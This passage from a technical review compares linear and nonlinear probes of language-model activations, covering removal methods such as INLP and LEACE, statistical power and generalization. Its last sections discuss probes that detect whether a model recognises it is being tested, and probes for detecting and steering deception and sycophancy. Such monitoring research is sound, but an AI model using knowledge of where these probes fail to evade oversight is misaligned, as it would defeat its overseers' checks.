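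Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in real models. They trained classifiers on data in which the property never varied, so that the classifiers could not learn to use it, and then removed the property with INLP. On MultiNLI, with negation as the property, accuracy on contradictions fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the property, accuracy fell below 60%. Some of this damage may come from running INLP for many rounds, but stopping early did not solve the problem. In an artificial dataset, the classifier relied on the unwanted property more after a few rounds than at the start.

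Other linear methods do less damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the BERT experiment with two alternatives. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, the line from the average vector for that label to the average of all the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before removal.

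| What the researchers deleted | Dependency labels | 45 tags | 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP directions | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean-projection directions | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| LEACE directions | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |

For two of the three properties, random deletion did more harm than INLP, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT uses them. But the comparison was hardly fair, because random deletion removed more dimensions. INLP needed 779 directions to remove dependency labels, and deleting 779 random directions leaves nothing of BERT's 768-dimensional vectors. INLP's directions overlap, so deleting the same number removes less. In a version of the experiment with masked words, deleting 738 of them removed only 425 independent dimensions.

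The two alternatives deleted at most 45 directions, and deleting the same number at random lowered performance by less than half a point. These methods give much better evidence that BERT uses all three properties. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Removing dependency labels lowered performance by 85 points with INLP and 7 with LEACE, although both target linear information. Choosing linear probes therefore does not determine how much a model appears to rely on a property.

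In the negation example, mean projection would correctly remove *p* and leave *m* unchanged, because the average vectors are (2, 0) with negation and (−2, 0) without it. But if the cases (1, 1) and (−1, −1) were more common than the others, the line between the averages would tilt toward *m*, and the projection would also remove some information about contradiction.

### Do simpler probes find used features more often?

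Few studies compare probe families by how their findings affect a model's output. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) did so for neurons, the individual numbers in a representation. It ranked the 768 neurons in each of three layers of multilingual BERT by their importance for properties such as tense and gender. One ranking used the weights of a linear probe. Another used a Gaussian probe, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and can separate classes with a curved boundary. The third used no probe and sorted neurons by how much their average values differed between classes.

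The Gaussian probe was usually more accurate, especially with few neurons, but it was less selective. To test whether BERT uses the top-ranked neurons, Antverg and Belinkov shifted them toward their average values for another class, such as from present to past tense. They counted how often BERT's prediction changed only in that property, as from "makes" to "made". The table gives this share for layer 2, with the number of neurons shifted in brackets.

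| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Ranking without a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

Over layers 2, 7 and 12, the linear ranking beat the Gaussian one in eight of nine cases, although the Gaussian probe usually read the properties better. This result is the best evidence here that a simpler probe finds features the model uses. The ranking without a probe beat the linear one in only five of the nine cases, but it never needed more neurons and usually needed fewer. It had an advantage, though, because the edit moved each neuron in proportion to the same difference in averages that this ranking sorts by.

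In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) directly compared edits based on linear and MLP probes. In sentences like "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", they edited BERT's vector at the blank to change the subject's grammatical number. They then used separate probes to check whether the edit had changed that number and whether it had left the number of the nearby noun, "keys", unchanged. They combined the two results into one reliability score, the harmonic mean, which is low if either result is poor.

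Edits based on MLP probes were more reliable in early and middle layers, and those based on linear probes were more reliable in later layers. No method was reliable in every layer, and the more reliable methods had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. These results contradict a general preference for simple probes. They also contradict the worry in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that a more powerful intervention will do more collateral damage, at least for the one other property that Canby and colleagues checked. The comparison is not perfectly balanced because all three nonlinear methods changed the subject's number to the opposite value, while two of the three linear methods only removed it, and removal was generally much less reliable. The checks also relied on probes, so they could have missed traces or damage left by an edit.

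The claim that simple probes more often find features the model uses is unproven. A linear probe did better than a Gaussian one at choosing neurons, but MLP probes guided better edits in BERT's early and middle layers. Both comparisons used BERT models and grammatical properties, so the evidence is too narrow to favor either family in general. A successful edit can justify the probe behind it only for the property and layer tested, so a researcher who moves to another layer has to test the probe again.

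## How much the choice of probe changes findings

Using a different probe on the same representations may change the score, the ranking of models or layers, and how well the probe generalizes to new data, and these can change separately. For example, if an MLP probe scores three points higher than a linear one at every layer, the best layer stays the same, but if it scores ten points higher at one layer and no higher at the others, the researcher may reach a different conclusion about the model.

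### Rankings of sentence embeddings

Researchers who compared linear and MLP probes before 2020 often reported the same trends with both, though Belinkov found the evidence thin. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) tested this claim systematically in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*. They used seven ways of turning an English sentence into a vector, from averaged word embeddings to BERT, and nine properties, such as whether the subject is singular or plural.

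Eger and colleagues trained four classifiers on 2,000 to 100,000 examples: logistic regression, which is a linear probe; an MLP; a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees; and Naive Bayes, which treats the activations as independent of one another once the class is known. Each combination of classifier and training size gives seven scores per property, one for each kind of embedding. They correlated these scores between combinations and averaged the correlations over the properties.

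| Classifiers compared | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and MLP | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| MLP and random forest | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Random forest and naive Bayes | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| MLP and naive Bayes | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Logistic regression and naive Bayes | 0.20 | −0.06 |

When only the training size changed, the average correlation was 0.81 for logistic regression and 0.84 for the MLP. Replacing a linear probe with an MLP therefore affected the comparison about as much as changing the amount of training data did.

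The figures for naive Bayes may be low simply because it was a bad probe. It assumes that features are independent, but activations are far from independent, and it was the only classifier that the researchers did not tune. They also counted every correlation with a p-value above 0.2 as zero. With seven embeddings, that covers everything between about −0.55 and 0.55, so the averages leave out any weak agreement.

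Eger and colleagues recommend the settings whose rankings agree most with those of the other settings. Logistic regression with 10,000 examples agreed most, while 100,000 examples, the standard size at the time, was among the least stable. They warn that a region of stability is not a "region of truth". Choosing settings by agreement also favors logistic regression and MLPs, because these two resemble each other more than the other classifiers do.

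### Scores on newer models

Several recent studies have compared linear and MLP probes on large language models, and the gap in performance is usually small. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compares logistic regression with a 256-unit MLP for detecting hallucinations in three models on three datasets. The two probes are within 0.002 AUROC of each other for all nine model-dataset pairs, and both average 0.952.

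The title points to an explanation. Suppose the activations for each class follow a normal distribution, with different means μ₁ and μ₀ but the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations vary together. Then

log [p(*h* | yes) / p(*h* | no)] = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *h* + constant.

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so the best possible classifier is linear and an MLP cannot improve on it.

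*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* reports the opposite for a very similar-sounding property. After controlling for confounders (other differences between the classes that a probe could exploit), it finds that the MLP beats all three linear probes at every layer from the tenth on, in all three models. Confounders may be easy for a linear probe to read, so removing them would leave more room for an MLP to improve, but this is a guess. The paper also mentions earlier work suggesting that an MLP can appear to perform better because the linear probe has a poor estimate of Σ, which has over eight million distinct entries for vectors of 4,096 numbers.

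Which probe does better can also depend on the dataset. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, the MLP almost always did worse than the linear probe on the dataset of 565 examples. On a second dataset, with 15,384 examples, the MLP did better in all 12 comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.032. An MLP needs more data to fit well, so the larger dataset probably helped, but the two datasets also differ in content.

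Gaps this small may be due to chance. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, examined how many test examples a researcher needs to detect a difference between two probing setups. They used McNemar's test, which considers only the examples that one setup gets right and the other gets wrong, and aimed for at least an 80% chance of a significant result.

In one comparison, they used logistic regression and an MLP with 20 hidden units to detect whether a sentence encoded by multilingual BERT had two neighboring words in the wrong order. Even 16,384 test sentences were not enough to tell the two probes apart, although the same probes differed at predicting sentence length. Differences between models were easier to detect. A test set of 4,096 sentences was enough to distinguish BERT from GloVe on verb tense, but 1,024 sentences were not. Just 256 were enough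 to distinguish BERT from a copy that the researchers had damaged by training it on scrambled text.

Zhu and colleagues' formula for choosing a dataset size is less trustworthy than these tests. It relies on a bound that grows with the number of functions in the probe family. A probe with *D* + 1 weights, each with 2³² possible values, can compute up to (2³²)ᴰ⁺¹ functions, but Zhu and colleagues count only 2³² × (*D* + 1). For vectors of 4,096 numbers and 65,536 training examples, their count gives a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points. The correct count gives a margin of over 100 points, which is too wide to guarantee anything.

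### When equal scores are weak evidence of linearity

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) probed four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters for whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They had a language model rewrite 500 exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. Their main probe was logistic regression, trained on the textbook versions.

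An MLP with 128 hidden units raised the AUROC by 0.037 on average over logistic regression. Mishra and colleagues do not consider this gain meaningful and conclude that the truth signal is mostly linear, mainly because the two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 cases. But they note elsewhere that overlapping intervals do not show that two conditions are equal. With 200 test items, the intervals extend about 0.06 in each direction. Both probes answered the same items, so a paired test such as McNemar's would have been more sensitive. The researchers also chose each layer because logistic regression did best there, which puts the MLP at a disadvantage.

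In the same study, logistic regression lost 0.031 when applied to medical specialties missing from its training set. The gain from the MLP is larger, so a reader who accepts the loss as a real effect has little reason to dismiss the gain.

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, compared linear and nonlinear probes for spatial relations in Llama 3.2 3B. At layers 8, 16 and 24, the linear probe was 100% accurate, and the nonlinear probe was 100%, 100% and 97% accurate. They take this as evidence that the model encodes spatial relations linearly. However, each sentence states the relation explicitly, as in "The cup is above the table", so a probe only has to recover which of six phrases, such as "above" or "behind", occurred. Both probes can do that easily, so their near-perfect accuracy cannot show how the model represents space.

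### Probes on new data

A performance gap between probes on familiar data may disappear or reverse on new data. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency levels from their writing. They used seven embedding models and 6,049 texts from nine corpora in seven languages. Three of their five probe families were linear: linear regression, logistic regression, and ordinal regression, which learns its own spacing between levels. The other two were MLPs, one that predicts a number and one that classifies.

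The researchers tested each probe on unseen texts from the training corpora, and then on a whole corpus left out of training. They measured agreement with the human ratings by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The table gives the results for two of the probes, each at its best layer.

| Embedding model | Vector length | Same corpora: linear regression | Same corpora: MLP classifier | New corpus: linear regression | New corpus: MLP classifier |
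|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Large | 1,024 | 0.640 | 0.696 | 0.520 | 0.451 |
| Gemma 0.3B | 768 | 0.659 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1,024 | 0.682 | 0.704 | 0.451 | 0.391 |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.624 | 0.635 | 0.418 | 0.399 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2,560 | 0.672 | 0.734 | 0.404 | 0.468 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 0.677 | 0.740 | 0.377 | 0.473 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 0.602 | 0.677 | 0.367 | 0.459 |

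On the same corpora, linear regression and the MLP classifier rank the models in a fairly similar order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.64. On new corpora the correlation is −0.68, so models that rank high with one probe tend to rank low with the other. Qwen3 8B ranks sixth with linear regression and first with the MLP classifier.

Vector length may explain much of this reversal. On new corpora, linear regression does best on the three models with the shortest vectors. With long vectors, it fits up to 4,096 weights to roughly 5,000 texts, so it could easily overfit. A different weight penalty might change the order again.

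When each probe is scored at its best layer, the MLP classifier is the best of the five families for six of the seven models on the same corpora, but for only one on new corpora. When scores are averaged over layers instead, it is the best on new corpora for four of the seven models, so these results do not establish that simple probes transfer better.

The change of corpus mattered more than the choice of probe. The average score over all models, probes and layers fell from 0.587 to 0.379. The score of a baseline that used only text length and average sentence and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes' lead over this baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, and Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had mostly learned features of particular corpora.

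Mishra and colleagues also found that the corpus mattered most. Their logistic probe lost 0.095 AUROC when the writing style changed, but 0.12 on one new set of exam questions and 0.21 on another. A difference-of-means probe, whose weights are μ₁ − μ₀, lost slightly less when the style changed (0.075). On clinical notes, the hardest style, it scored 0.070 higher than logistic regression. The researchers suspect that logistic regression had overfit to the textbook style.

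*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a clearer case of a nonlinear probe failing. Its probes predict whether a model's answer draws on the prompt or on what the model learned in training. In one test, the researchers added decoys based on the answer string. The MLP probe's accuracy fell to 54.1%, close to guessing, while the linear probe stayed well above chance. The researchers infer that the MLP had relied on repeated names. An ordinary test set would not have exposed this, because repetition remains a useful clue there.

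### Items that a probe can memorize

The choice of probe can also affect the baseline more than the model. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 common probing datasets and found that many test items also appear in the training data. They removed the items that a probe could answer by memorizing its training set, and compared BERT with an untrained copy. The table gives tagging accuracy on the Penn Treebank. The first row is calculated from the percentage drops they report.

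| Test items | Linear: BERT | Linear: untrained | MLP: BERT | MLP: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.8 | 66.0 | 97.1 | 82.9 |
| Without memorizable items | 83.3 | 24.8 | 84.3 | 48.8 |

Switching from the linear probe to the MLP changed BERT's score by at most one point, but it raised the untrained network's score by 17 points on all items and 24 on the filtered ones. Judged by BERT's accuracy alone, the choice of probe hardly matters, but BERT's advantage over the untrained network on all items fell from 31 points with the linear probe to 14 with the MLP. Filtering the items increased this advantage by 28 points with the linear probe and 21 with the MLP, so the test set mattered at least as much as the probe. However, the filtered set is unusual because it contains only words that are missing from the training set or have more than one tag there.

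The choice of probe changes the conclusion on another task, predicting whether two words are linked in the dependency tree. On the filtered items, the linear probe scored 64.5% on BERT and 63.1% on the untrained copy, while the MLP scored 86.7% and 80.1%. BERT's lead is 1.4 points with the linear probe and 6.6 with the MLP. The linear probe alone would suggest that BERT learned almost nothing about which words are linked.

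The linear probe was bound to do badly because of its input. Ray Choudhury and Kalra gave each probe the average of the two words' vectors, and a linear probe of an average computes

*w* · (*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ)/2 + *c* = (*w* · *r*ᵢ)/2 + (*w* · *r*ⱼ)/2 + *c*.

The linear probe scores each word separately and adds the results, so it cannot check whether the two words fit together, as in the same-sign problem. Its failure shows that the task requires comparing the words, but provides little evidence about BERT.

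### Prompts and other unreported choices

A single kind of probe can also lead to opposite conclusions. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines attempts to measure whether a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. Researchers build a difference-of-means probe from prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that resemble ordinary use. Two published studies gave opposite answers on whether larger models score higher.

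Noël wrote six phrasings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, and placed them around identical task text. Pairing each of the first six with each of the second gives 36 pairs. Noël kept the probe, the test items and the four Qwen2.5 models the same throughout. The correlation between score and model size was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. Both published correlations fall inside this range.

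A correlation over four models is weak evidence by itself, but the trends were not just noise. When Noël split the test items in half, the two halves gave similar slopes for each pair of prompts. Two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations.

Differences between the four models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Much more came from models responding differently to different prompts. More test items would not solve this problem, but more prompts would help. Noël estimates that a fair comparison of models needs at least nine pairs. In a separate analysis, details that papers often leave out, such as which tokens to include in the average, accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single factor.

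Noël did not compare classifiers, so the study cannot show whether prompts matter more than the choice of probe. But a researcher who tried ten classifiers with one pair of prompts could get the same trend from all ten and still be wrong about model size.

### Detection and explanation

Many of the probes in these studies are meant to detect something, such as a hallucination, while a system is in use. For that purpose, an MLP that catches more hallucinations than a linear probe on new data is the better detector, even if it computes part of the answer itself. A developer can therefore choose a detector by its performance on held-out data and the cost of running it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example, evaluates linear probes alongside more elaborate probes and classifiers that are themselves language models.

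The held-out data have to resemble the data the probe will be used on. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds. The AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies, and 0.80 for whether a reply followed the user's instruction. A developer who tested an instruction probe only on familiar kinds of conversation would overestimate how well it works on others. Developers also need one held-out set for choosing the probe and another for reporting its performance, because the best score among many candidates is partly due to luck.

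An explanatory study uses the probe's score as evidence for a claim about the language model, and held-out performance is not enough to choose a probe for that purpose. The multiplying probe from the same-sign example is right on every new example whether or not the model itself compares *a* with *b*, so selecting by held-out performance would favor it in both cases. New test examples can show that a probe memorized its training examples, but not that it learned a correct rule and applied it to the activations.

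Surface clues cause a similar problem. In Noël's study, a classifier that only counted words separated the two classes of test items with an AUROC of 0.993. A detector may use such clues as long as they remain reliable, but a researcher who wants to show that a model represents the fact that it is being tested has to rule them out.

The probe that best detects a behavior may also be a poor guide to what influences the model's behavior. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared logistic regression with difference-of-means probes on Llama 3.1 8B. They used each probe's direction both to detect a behavior and to steer the model toward it by adding the direction to the activations. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better at detection and difference-of-means was better at steering. The result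 was reversed for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They attribute this reversal partly to the data. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection.
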